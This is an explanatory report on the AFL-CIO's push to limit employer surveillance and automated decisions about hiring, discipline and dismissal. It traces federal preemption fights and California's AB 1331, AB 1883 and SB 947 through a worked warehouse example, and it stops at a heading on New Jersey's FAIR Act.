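# The AFL-CIO on workplace AI, algorithmic management and worker surveillance

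## The federation, its policy documents and the practices they address

The American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO) is the largest federation of trade unions in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 65 unions and 15 million workers in June 2026. Its member unions, known as affiliates, organize teachers, nurses, actors, flight attendants and construction workers, among others. The federation wants limits on the software that employers use to watch workers and to help make decisions about hiring, scheduling, pay, discipline and dismissal. It also wants unions to bargain over this software before employers install it.

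The federation's highest body is its constitutional convention, which normally meets every four years. Delegates from the affiliates and from state and local labor bodies vote on resolutions that set the federation's policy. Between conventions, the federation is governed by an Executive Council made up of the federation's officers and its vice presidents, most of whom lead affiliates. The Council also writes many of the resolutions. For the June 2026 convention in Minneapolis, it submitted the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7*, which contains a chapter on AI. Local bodies can submit resolutions too. New York City's central labor council, NYC CLC (2026), reported that delegates had unanimously adopted its resolution on the workers of September 11.

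None of these votes binds an employer. Federal labor law obliges a private employer to bargain with the union that a majority of workers in a given group have chosen, and that union is normally an affiliate or one of its locals. So the federation can lobby, train and advise, but the affiliate's own negotiators have to win the contract clause that limits a scanner or a camera. (The federation's Department for Professional Employees, a coalition of 24 unions, advises on such clauses.)

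Affiliates also make their own policy, and they disagree with one another. The public employees' union AFSCME drew up a separate resolution for its August convention in Chicago (*Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, 2026). The flight attendants' leader, Sara Nelson, thought the Minneapolis resolution fell short, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. The building trades want the jobs that data center construction brings, and Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* describes union leaders at the convention rejecting a moratorium on it. The federation has to write AI resolutions that can win votes from workers who build data centers as well as those who fear the software that runs in them.

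### One worker, from application to dismissal

The software at issue does several jobs, and an example helps explain the terms for it. A woman applies to pick orders in a warehouse. A program scores her application against the records of earlier hires, and a recruiter calls only the applicants with the highest scores. The program is an automated decision system, which is software whose output makes a decision about a worker or applicant, or helps a manager make one. It counts as one even though a recruiter makes the offer. Nobody has monitored her yet, because she entered the data herself.

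After she gets the job, she uses a handheld scanner that records each item she picks and the exact second she picks it. Her badge logs the doors she opens, and a camera covers her aisle. This is electronic monitoring, the collection of data on workers' activity, location, communications or bodies using devices or software. Monitoring need not lead to an automated decision; for example, a guard might look at the footage only after a theft.

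Algorithmic management is the use of monitoring data and automated decision systems to direct, evaluate, schedule or discipline workers. For example, a warehouse might set a target of 100 items an hour and use software that warns anyone whose average for a shift falls below 95. A worker picks 100 items an hour for seven and a half hours of an eight-hour shift and loses the other half hour to a bathroom trip and a blocked aisle. Her average is 93.75, so she gets a warning. The scheduling program then gives the better shifts to people without warnings. After her third warning, the system drafts a dismissal notice and a supervisor signs it.

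Human review means a check by a person with the information and the authority to change an automated decision. A supervisor's signature does not meet that definition if the supervisor sees only the figure 93.75 or has to sign whatever the system drafts.

The AFL-CIO's Workers First principles, the 2025 statement at the center of its AI policy, describe workers punished for not smiling enough or for taking a bathroom break, surveillance systems that alert managers when someone says the word "union", and employers who sell workers' data. The statement cites no case or figure for any of these, so the examples show what worries the federation but not how often it happens. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, has said that an Amazon worker with back pain was refused a reassignment because of an algorithm and later died on the job. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be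 labor's next big battleground* reports her account but gives no date or place for the death.

At the same event, Shuler cited a federation survey of more than 1,200 workers. Ninety-four percent said employers should tell them about AI monitoring, and 95% said employers should not use AI for hiring, firing or setting pay. The results deserve some caution because the federation campaigns on these issues. The second figure is still awkward for the federation, because those respondents wanted a ban, while the Workers First principles include only a human reviewer and a right of appeal.

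### From the 2019 commission to Resolution 7

The policy predates the recent campaign. In 2019 the federation's Commission on the Future of Work and Unions reported on how technology and other changes were affecting work, and on what unions should do about them. According to the AFL-CIO press release that launched the Workers First initiative, Shuler created the AFL-CIO Technology Institute in 2021 to work on technology with unions, government, universities and employers. In March 2026 the Institute and the federation held a summit on AI with workers, lawmakers and policy experts, which the federation's news service covered in *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026).

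In the summer of 2025 the federation added a State Federation AI Task Force to push for AI legislation in states and cities. A state federation is the AFL-CIO's body in one state, and two of their presidents chair the task force: Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts and Lorena Gonzalez of California. Then, on October 15, 2025, came the Workers First principles, which Axios reported in *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). There are eight:

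1. **Labor rights and bargaining.** Employers should negotiate the adoption of new technology with unions, and give notice, income support and retraining where jobs disappear.
2. **Guardrails at work.** Workers should know what data employers collect and opt in to the collection; a person should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal them.
3. **Copyright and intellectual property.** Developers should get consent from creative workers, and pay them, before training AI on their work.
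4. **Training.** Joint labor-management programs and registered apprenticeships should prepare workers for AI, in place of quick courses.
5. **Worker voice in research.** Workers and unions should take part in AI research and development, above all where taxpayers fund it.
6. **Transparency and accountability.** Workers should get plain explanations and be free to override AI on professional grounds; companies whose systems cause harm should be liable.
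7. **Government procurement.** Public agencies should refuse to buy harmful systems and should negotiate with unions early in development.
8. **Civil rights and democracy.** The law should bar discriminatory algorithms and punish the use of AI to undermine elections.

The second and sixth matter most for monitoring and automated decisions. Both state aims without defining adequate review, setting a time limit for appeals or specifying the amount of a fine. A legislator or union negotiator who wanted to use them would have to supply those details.

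Resolution 7 repeats the eight headings almost word for word and adds a campaign with three objectives. The first, guardrails, calls for "worker-centered legislation in every state" against discrimination, invasions of privacy, insecure data and harm to workers' health. For government, the resolution goes further than the principles. It says technology in the public sector should not make "rights-determining decisions" at all, whereas the second principle would let software decide as long as a person reviews the result. The second objective, guarantees, covers job loss and calls for government, employers and technology companies to share the cost of a stronger safety net. The third, growth and opportunity, includes a demand that public and private employers bargain over the development of AI as well as its deployment. The federation promised to expand its policy training for state and local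 bodies to carry out the campaign. The AI chapter names one bill, the NO FAKES Act on deepfakes, and none on monitoring or automated dismissal.

This wording comes from the text the Executive Council submitted. Axios reported that the delegates passed the resolution easily, and the line it quotes, a demand that politicians choose between Big Tech and working people, matches the submitted text. *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*, from the local body North Shore AFL-CIO, lists the same subjects for the adopted version, including workplace surveillance and bargaining over technological change. But Bloomberg Law mentions a call for transparency when employers use AI in hiring, and the submitted AI chapter does not mention hiring. The delegates may have amended the chapter, or the reporter may have had in mind the sixth principle, which does mention hiring.

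### State legislatures, Congress and preemption

Roughly nine in ten American workers do not belong to a union, and for most of them a statute is the only likely source of the protections the federation wants. Congress has not passed one. "No one has the will," Shuler said at the National Press Club. But by the federation's count in October 2025, legislators in all 50 states had introduced AI measures and about 40 states had passed some, though the count includes AI laws of every kind. Unions were already working with state lawmakers across the country on workplace rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (2025). The largest result so far came on September 30, 2026, when California's governor signed workplace AI bills sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

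Many states will pass no laws on these practices, and federal law limits what the others can do. The National Labor Relations Act displaces most state law on private-sector collective bargaining, so a state can require a warehouse to tell workers about its scanners but generally cannot require it to bargain over them.

In response to that second gap, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Economic Policy Institute (a think tank close to labor) and two other groups organized a letter in spring 2026. Its 42 signatories include the federation itself, several affiliates, and civil rights and technology groups. The text appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signatories ask Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation and set a national baseline, and they ask House Democrats' new commission on AI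 to give weight to members who know labor issues. They want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", because a fixed national rule would soon be out of date. They endorse no particular bill and propose no rule for monitoring or dismissal. The letter's polling, in which 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats favor keeping existing rules for AI security, is not about the workplace.

The phrase about floors and ceilings refers to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Federal wage law is a floor, and many states set a higher minimum wage. Federal law on employee benefit plans is closer to a ceiling because it displaces most state rules on those plans, even generous ones.

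The federation first fought AI preemption in the 2025 budget bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A compromise amendment cut the period to five years. In a letter to senators of June 30, 2025, the federation's director of government affairs, Calemine (2025), called the compromise worse than the original. The compromise would also have suspended common law, the judge-made rules on fraud, negligence and privacy, where it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on technology companies. A worker harmed by a faulty system could then have lost both the protection of the state statute and the right to sue. Calemine added that either version would block AI legislation in about 40 states, and that governors and attorneys general of both parties wanted the provision removed. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

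Industry favors a single national rule because fifty sets of requirements cost more to comply with than one, because that cost falls hardest on start-ups, and because a large state can in effect legislate for the others when developers sell the same model everywhere. Similar reasoning underlies President Trump's executive order of December 2025 and, in part, the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the reasons the two representatives gave. A federal minimum that states can exceed does not meet this objection, since a company with warehouses in twenty states could still face twenty different rules stricter than the federal one. But employers already comply with different state rules on wages and sick leave, and they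 can configure a scanner system site by site. The argument for uniformity is much stronger for the developer of a general model than for the employer who uses one.

Congress has been moving toward that distinction. The June draft, quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. A later, narrower bill from the same two sponsors, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting obligations on AI developers. States could still regulate deployers, the organizations that use AI. In November Trahan proposed going further by letting any more protective state law stand. These details come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which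 also covers the administration's separate efforts.

Those efforts have put pressure on states but have not preempted their laws. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the December order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered automated decisions about employment. By then Colorado had replaced the act with a weaker law based on notice, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original act.

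Congress had not passed a preemption statute by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard may follow but expect the patchwork of state laws to survive. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the warehouse in the example would be a deployer, and a state could still regulate its scanners and dismissal notices. A company that writes its own warehouse software is harder to classify, since it is both developer and deployer. A court that read "developer" broadly might strike down a state requirement that such a company have its software audited. That seems unlikely, because the bill summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) ties preemption to catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable models, and a program that counts picks per hour poses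 no such risk.

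## Monitoring workers and collecting their data

The AFL-CIO's Workers First principles demand disclosure and opt-in consent when employers collect or use workers' data. The principles also call for protection against employers who use AI to undermine organizing, for example by listening in on bathroom conversations, tracking "troublemakers" or changing schedules to keep a union from forming.

The June 2026 convention added a demand about safety. AFL-CIO's *Resolution 8*, in the text the Executive Council submitted, calls for guardrails against AI that "promotes continuous surveillance and monitoring of workers instead of hazards". It also objects to algorithmic management that produces unsafe schedules, an unsafe work pace or retaliation, and to making workers liable for checking that an AI system is accurate. The words "instead of hazards" limit the first objection. It covers a warehouse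 that straps sensors to pickers to warn those who bend badly, if the warehouse doesn't also lower its shelves to prevent back injuries. It doesn't cover a device that stops a forklift when someone steps in front of it.

The opt-in demand has no such limit, and it needs one. Read literally, it would let the picker in the warehouse example refuse to have her scans recorded, and the warehouse would then lose track of its stock. Shuler put the demand more narrowly in a statement on two federal bills, which Senator Markey's office published in *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act*. She said nobody should "have sensitive personal information collected without their consent". A rule for sensitive data, such as health records or fingerprints, would be much easier to apply, but it would not cover the picks per hour that can get a worker fired.

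The case for these demands is that monitoring is widespread and often hidden, that it harms workers' health and deters them from organizing, and that existing law does not stop it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### How common monitoring is, and its effects on health

Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) reports a national survey of 1,273 US workers that Alexander Hertel-Fernandez designed and the polling company YouGov conducted in July 2024. Sixty-eight percent of workers reported at least one form of electronic monitoring. Monitoring of work computers and phones was the most common, while between 27% and 45% reported cameras, location tracking or productivity tracking. About a third said an automated system set their schedules at least some of the time, and about as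 many said the same of their tasks. Monitoring was about twice as common in organizations with 1,000 or more workers (88%) as in those with fewer than ten (43%).

Monitoring was already widespread in 2024. It is harder to show that much of it is hidden, because workers cannot report a system they do not know about, and some may believe in one that does not exist. There are certainly cases, though. Olivia Stober, a former retail worker, told CBS News' *Your boss could be watching* that her boss watched and listened through the store's cameras, then texted or called when she failed to greet a customer properly. She knew about the monitoring because of these messages, and might not have known if her boss had just cut her hours without explanation.

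Hertel-Fernandez compared workers whose employers tracked their productivity "all the time" with workers who reported no such tracking. Forty-six percent of the constantly tracked workers said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, against 15% of those who reported no tracking. They were also more likely to have anxiety at work (53% against 41%), to have been injured on the job in the past year (about 9% against 4%), and to have had an injury that needed medical attention (7% against 2%). These differences persisted after he adjusted for the characteristics of workers and their workplaces.

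These results are correlations from one survey at one point in time. Employers may monitor dangerous jobs more, and statistical adjustment may not fully capture how dangerous each job is. An employer might also install monitoring after a run of accidents, in which case the injuries led to the monitoring. Only about 90 people in the whole sample reported an injury, so the injury percentages rest on few cases. A stronger test would follow similar warehouses before and after some of them introduced tracking. The result on work pace is the most persuasive, partly because the difference is so large and partly because someone who gets a warning below 95 picks an hour has an obvious reason to hurry.

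Investigations of single employers have also been inconclusive. Washington State's labor regulator cited Amazon after finding that its practices, including productivity tracking, forced workers to move at unsafe speeds, but a judge later cleared the company of those citations.

The purpose of monitoring seems to matter a great deal. Equitable Growth reports no link between poor health and monitoring that workers thought was there to protect them or improve their performance. The link was much stronger where workers thought their employer used monitoring to discipline them or discourage them from speaking up. This supports Resolution 8's focus on harmful uses more than it supports a demand for consent to all monitoring. Unions do not keep monitoring out of the workplace. Their members were more likely than other workers to report it (85% against 64%) and much more likely to say it served health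 and safety (65% against 37%).

### Surveillance of organizing

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who organize or act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. According to a legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, has held that an employer breaks the law by installing new monitoring in response to protected activity, using existing technology to discover that activity, or creating the impression of doing either. In a warehouse, for example, a camera that has covered the aisle for years is lawful, but a manager breaks the law by going back through the footage to see who took a union leaflet. It is also unlawful for a manager to tell a picker "I know who was at your meeting", even if no footage exists.

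The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) has used these rules to argue against new state laws. In a letter to state senators, *AB 1331 (Elhawary) Workplace Surveillance* (2025), it pointed out that federal law already forbids employers to spy on organizing. But the prohibition is hard to enforce, because a worker has to find out about the surveillance and file a charge within six months, and the board cannot fine an employer that loses. The letter cites *Stern Produce* (2024), a case the company won in a federal appeals court. A delivery driver had covered the camera inside his truck during a break, and a supervisor texted him that this was against company rules. The board held that the text created an impression of surveillance, but the court disagreed.

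Jennifer Abruzzo, then the board's general counsel and chief prosecutor, tried to extend the rules in an October 2022 memo. She proposed that the board presume a violation wherever an employer's monitoring and algorithmic management, taken together, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could answer that it had a legitimate need and had kept the monitoring as narrow as that need allowed. Even if it won on this point, it would normally have to tell workers which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the data. The proposal would have required much of the disclosure the federation wants without a new statute. The board had not adopted it when Abruzzo's acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The withdrawal left the board's earlier rulings in place, because a general counsel's memo sets out what the prosecutor will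 argue and does not make law.

Nobody has good figures on how many workers surveillance deters from organizing. Equitable Growth cites surveys of union organizers in which the share of union elections where the employer used electronic surveillance rose from 14% in 1999–2003 to 32% in 2016–2021. Organizers are well placed to notice surveillance, but they are also partisans, and their answers don't measure how many people stayed away from a meeting because of it. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 18% of workers thought their organization used monitoring to discourage discussion of workplace problems, but the survey did not measure whether the monitoring had that effect.

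### The Stop Spying Bosses Act

Outside union organizing, few American laws govern workplace monitoring. No general federal law requires private employers to tell workers about it. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of some electronic monitoring, and California's consumer privacy law gives employees of larger companies rights to notice of data collection and access to their data.

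Congressman Deluzio's office lists the AFL-CIO among the endorsers of the Stop Spying Bosses Act, a bill that would ban employers from collecting some kinds of worker data and require them to disclose any other collection. The bill would also set rules for automated decision systems and create a Privacy and Technology Division at the Department of Labor, which could update the rules as the technology changed. The federation had already backed an earlier version, according to Safety+Health's *Workers need protection from ‘spying bosses,’ two lawmakers say*. Senators introduced a companion to that version in February 2023.

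Senator Ed Markey introduced the current bill on June 18, 2026, with six other Democrats and Bernie Sanders, according to U.S. Congress' *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026). LegiScan's *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) shows no action since the Senate referred it to committee that day, and the House version has been in committee since June 23. Both bills expire when this Congress ends in early January. The sponsors can reintroduce them, but even with Democratic majorities, the bills would need either the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

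### California's laws on bathrooms and emotions

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on monitoring workers that the California Federation of Labor Unions had sponsored with the Teamsters. AB 1331 covers monitoring in bathrooms, and AB 1883 covers monitoring of emotions and neural data.

AB 1331 began as a much larger bill. The table compares the text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1331* (2025) with the law as enacted.

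| | Introduced, February 2025 | Enacted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected places | Bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, break rooms, smoking areas, lactation spaces, cafeterias and lounges; homes and personal vehicles unless monitoring is strictly necessary | Bathrooms |
| Breaks and off-duty hours | Employer must disable monitoring tools | No general rule |
| People covered | Employees, applicants and independent contractors | Employees |
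| Implanted tracking devices | Employer may not require them | No rule |
| Retaliation | Banned | No rule |
| Enforcement | Labor commissioner, public prosecutors and some suits by employees | Labor commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Penalty | $500 per employee for each violation | Up to $500 for each violation |

The Assembly passed the bill by 55 votes to 15 in June 2025. By then more than 70 business groups were fighting it, mainly over its rules for break rooms and cafeterias. CalChamber argued that hundreds of people may sit in a cafeteria at once and that its members had dealt with thefts, fights, stalking, drug sales and weapons in such places. The version then before the Senate would have allowed cameras there but not live monitoring, and employers could have reviewed footage only at the request of the police, a court or an employee who appeared in it. CalChamber added that the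 state's safety regulator was drafting a rule on workplace violence that encouraged video monitoring.

CalChamber's argument is a good one for cafeterias, since a guard who learns that someone has brought a gun into the building should be able to look at the cameras. The bill stalled on the Senate floor that year, and SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, credited its own lobbying. Supporters revived the bill in August 2026, and amendments that month removed locker rooms, changing areas and lactation spaces from its list of protected places and deleted its ban on retaliation. CalChamber's argument does not explain those cuts, because its letter had grouped locker rooms with bathrooms as places where people expect more privacy. An older California law still bans audio and video recording in locker rooms and changing rooms, but it does not ban other sensors there.

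Opposition also came from outside business. By the end, the opponents included more than 100 organizations, among them cities, counties, school boards and several police associations, according to the Senate analysis cited by CalMatters.

The older law already covers cameras and microphones in restrooms, so AB 1331 mainly affects other devices. The unions cited a sensor marketed for restrooms, which its maker claims can flag aggression from key words, and a portable toilet with 21 sensors that California transit agencies use. The ban applies to monitoring tools with or without AI, though the state federation's press release describes it only as a ban on AI surveillance in bathrooms. The law still lets an employer record when a worker enters and leaves, and require her to carry a badge inside if the badge has no camera, microphone or AI.

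This changes little for the warehouse picker. She can leave her scanner outside the bathroom, but it records no picks while she is away, so her average still falls and the system sends a warning. California's 2021 law on warehouse quotas helps her more, because it forbids quotas that prevent workers from using the bathroom.

AB 1883 bars employers from using AI monitoring tools to recognize, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Call center software that scores an agent's voice for irritation would be illegal. The law may not cover a camera that checks whether a cashier smiles, since the employer could say that it measures only the shape of the mouth and doesn't infer feelings. The Workers First principles criticize punishment based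 on this kind of monitoring.

Earlier versions of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would also have banned tools that infer whether workers are engaged in protected activity such as organizing, and tools that infer religion or disability. Legislators dropped both bans and loosened the exception for safety. In the spring, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to make inferences about emotion, among other things. The final text permits a tool "to ensure safety" without repeating that condition. An employer could argue that it may infer workers' emotions whenever the purpose is safety, though a court might well reject a reading that exempts so much from the ban.

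Some opponents kept describing the bill as it stood before legislators narrowed it. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) said AB 1883 would severely restrict productivity monitoring and let employees sue. The enacted law does not restrict ordinary productivity monitoring. Whether employees can sue is less clear, because legislators deleted the clause authorizing lawsuits but left a line about employees recovering penalties.

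Neither law requires disclosure or opt-in consent. A separate bill, AB 1221, would have made employers give 30 days' written notice of a new monitoring tool, including the data it would collect, its purpose and why it was necessary. This requirement is close to the federation's first demand. The bill failed in February 2026, and CalChamber's *2025 major victories* (2026) lists it among the bills the chamber had blocked as impractical for employers. Another bill, SB 238, would have required an annual report to the state on every monitoring tool in use, but its author canceled a hearing on it in July. California's unions have so far won bans on practices that few employers would defend in public, but not rules on the everyday monitoring that most workers experience.

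### A camera in a delivery van

Suppose a delivery company fits each van with a camera that faces the driver. When the software detects a phone in the driver's hand, it sounds an alert and sends a short clip to a manager. Crashes fall, but the manager also uses the clips to suspend drivers.

Disclosure is easy because telling drivers about the camera costs the company almost nothing and makes them more likely to put the phone down. Opt-in consent is much harder. If drivers can refuse without penalty, the ones who text at the wheel have the most reason to refuse, and the risk falls on pedestrians who never agreed to it. If drivers can lose their jobs for refusing, their consent means very little. European data protection authorities are generally skeptical of employee consent for this reason. The Workers First principles include protection from retaliation for workers who appeal an automated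 decision, but they do not mention workers who refuse to have their data collected. Consent makes more sense for data the employer can do without, such as readings from a wellness app.

Resolution 8 seems to permit a camera that monitors van drivers for phone use, since a driver looking at a phone is a hazard. But if the company texts route changes and schedules so many stops that drivers read the texts while moving, the camera is monitoring the worker rather than the hazard, which is the schedule. The company could then prevent more crashes by holding its messages until the van is parked.

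The survey results are a reason to keep safety data out of discipline, but I think a complete ban on using the clips as evidence, which a union might want, goes too far. A driver who texts at 60 miles an hour every day would keep driving, and a company that had the clips and did nothing could be liable if that driver killed someone.

Under a narrower rule, a driver would get only the alert for a first lapse, unless it was serious. The company could discipline drivers for repeated or serious lapses, but only after a person had watched the clip and heard the driver's account. It would delete other footage quickly, and no manager could search that footage for conversations about a union.

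An affiliate could bargain for terms like these, but neither of California's new laws would require them. AB 1331 applies only in bathrooms, and AB 1883 wouldn't apply because holding a phone isn't an emotional state. If the vendor later adds a feature that flags angry drivers, AB 1883 would apply, but the company would invoke the law's safety exception, arguing that an angry driver is a danger on the road. A court would then have to decide how much the exception covers.

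## Automated decisions on hiring, scheduling, pay, discipline and dismissal

Suppose a warehouse's software flags a picker as too slow after her third warning, and a manager approves her dismissal four seconds later. The second Workers First principle requires a human to review automated decisions, and a four-second approval might pass as review. The sixth calls for people to "meaningfully review decisions", and the approval fails that test because the manager learned nothing beyond what the software supplied. The AFL-CIO clearly intends the stricter standard.

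The principles' other protections would also help the picker. With notice, she would have known before her first shift that the software counted a bathroom trip as slow work. An understandable explanation would have shown her the missing half hour behind the figure of 93.75. The principles also call for testing before and during use, which might have revealed that the software counts delays from blocked aisles against pickers. The AFL-CIO wants workers to have a right to appeal decisions on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing, so she could have appealed her first warning without fear of retaliation. A bar on discrimination would help her only if the target put a greater burden on a protected group, such as disabled workers.

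The federation's demand on liability is its least developed. It wants "significant financial penalties" for employers and AI companies that harm workers, but it does not explain how to divide the blame between them. For example, a warehouse might use software that scores workers' effort but cannot detect blocked aisles. Most of the fault lies with the warehouse if the vendor warned it about this limitation, but much of it lies with the vendor if it sold the score as a complete measure of effort.

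The federal No Robot Bosses Act would write most of this list into law. According to *No Robot Bosses Act of 2025*, a summary from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Bonamici, employers could not rely exclusively on an automated decision system for an employment decision, including hiring. They would have to test systems for bias before and during use, train the people who operate them, and disclose the systems' input and output data. The warehouse would argue that it did not rely exclusively on software, since a manager approved the dismissal. It would have more trouble showing that there was "independent, human oversight" before it used the output, which the bill also requires. A manager who reads only the recommendation, and whose bonus depends on the pick rate, is not meaningfully independent. Congress has not passed the bill, which expires in early January.

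### California's SB 7 and SB 947

In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, a broad bill sponsored by the state federation. By then, amendments had removed workers' rights to appeal and to sue. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13. In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and said the bill failed to address misuse directly. State senator Steven Choi (2025), in *Veto Request*, had also complained that it covered low-risk tools and let unions waive its rules in their contracts.

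The objection about notices had some merit, because a café that used an app to set shifts would have had to give its staff a written notice describing the app's data, its maker and the factors that most affected its output.

Newsom also argued that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency "partially covered" the issue, though Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that he did not explain how much of it they covered. Those rules, which larger businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when technology makes a significant decision without real human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she understands the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The four-second click fails that test, so the warehouse would owe the picker advance notice and either a way to opt out or an appeal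 to a human reviewer.

SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, is narrower than SB 7, the 2025 bill. The table compares SB 7, as described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026), with the enacted text of SB 947 in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | SB 7, vetoed 2025 | SB 947, enacted 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
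| Notice before use | 30 days, for systems affecting most employment decisions | None |
| Job applicants | Employer must disclose use of a system in hiring | No rule |
| Notice after a decision | For discipline, dismissal and deactivation | For discipline and dismissal |
| Access to data | Worker's own data | A description of the employee's own data |
| Appeal | None | None |
| Suits by workers | None | None |

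(Deactivation means cutting off a gig worker's access to an app.)

Under SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other supporting information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it.

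The four-second approval almost certainly breaks this law, because the manager corroborated nothing. It is harder to say whether the warehouse also relied "solely" on the software, since the law does not define the word. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar question under European privacy law in 2023. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the deactivation of several drivers, but the court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. A California court could reason the same way but would not be required to.

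Now suppose the manager spends a minute checking the scanner log, sees that the average was 93.75 on each of the three shifts, and approves the dismissal. He has used the data behind the output to corroborate it, so the warehouse has a good argument that it complied. But the log does not show that a pallet blocked the aisle, and nothing in SB 947 requires the manager to ask.

An earlier version of the bill, from June 2026, would have required a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators removed that requirement. Over successive drafts, they also removed a right for workers to sue and a right to a copy of the last 12 months of their data, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

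The warnings may cause the warehouse more trouble than the dismissal. If a warning counts as discipline, software that issues warnings without human involvement breaks the rule against sole reliance every time. SB 947 does not define discipline, so employers will probably argue that a warning is only feedback, but that argument is weak where three warnings lead to dismissal. The law does not cover the program that scored the picker's application. It also does not cover the scheduling program that gives her worse shifts, unless a court treats those shifts as punishment.

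After the dismissal, the warehouse must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. She can ask for a description of her data, but she can't appeal. The labor commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes 15 minutes of a manager's time at $40 an hour, it costs $10. An employer considering only the $500 penalty would expect to save money by skipping the review if it thought the chance of a penalty was below 2%. The possibility of punitive damages and attorney's fees in court makes skipping the review riskier.

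A larger weakness is the word "primarily", because the employer is the first to judge whether it relied primarily on the software. If it records the manager's own observations as the main reason, it sends no notice, and the picker may never learn that she had grounds to complain. SB 947 partly addresses this by making the employer prove compliance once someone has shown that it used a system for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision". "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from drafts that covered gig workers. An employer could argue that this wording doesn't shift the burden for dismissals, although the same sentence later mentions termination.

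### Whether California acted first

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that SB 947 would be the first law of its kind in the nation. In a statement the California Federation of Labor Unions released the day Newsom signed the bill, Massachusetts union leader Chrissy Lynch went further, calling California the first state to pass "meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace".

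Lynch's claim is hard to defend. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. A broader Illinois law, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion, discipline or discharge, and requires them to tell workers when they use it for those purposes. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to get an independent bias audit of their hiring and promotion software and publish a summary.

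Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced, required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, as Legal Dive reported. It also let people appeal adverse decisions, including employment decisions, with human review where technically feasible.

McNerney's narrower claim is better supported, because none of these laws required a person to corroborate the software's output before an employer fired someone. But the picker already has a right to be notified in Illinois, which SB 947 will not give her in California.

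New York City's experience also shows the risk of laws that let employers judge whether they are covered. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for the required disclosures. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some employers were surely breaking the law, but others may have decided that their software had too small a role in hiring to count, and outsiders could not tell the two groups apart. California employers will have similar room to decide that they did not "primarily" rely on a system.

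### New Jersey's FAIR Act

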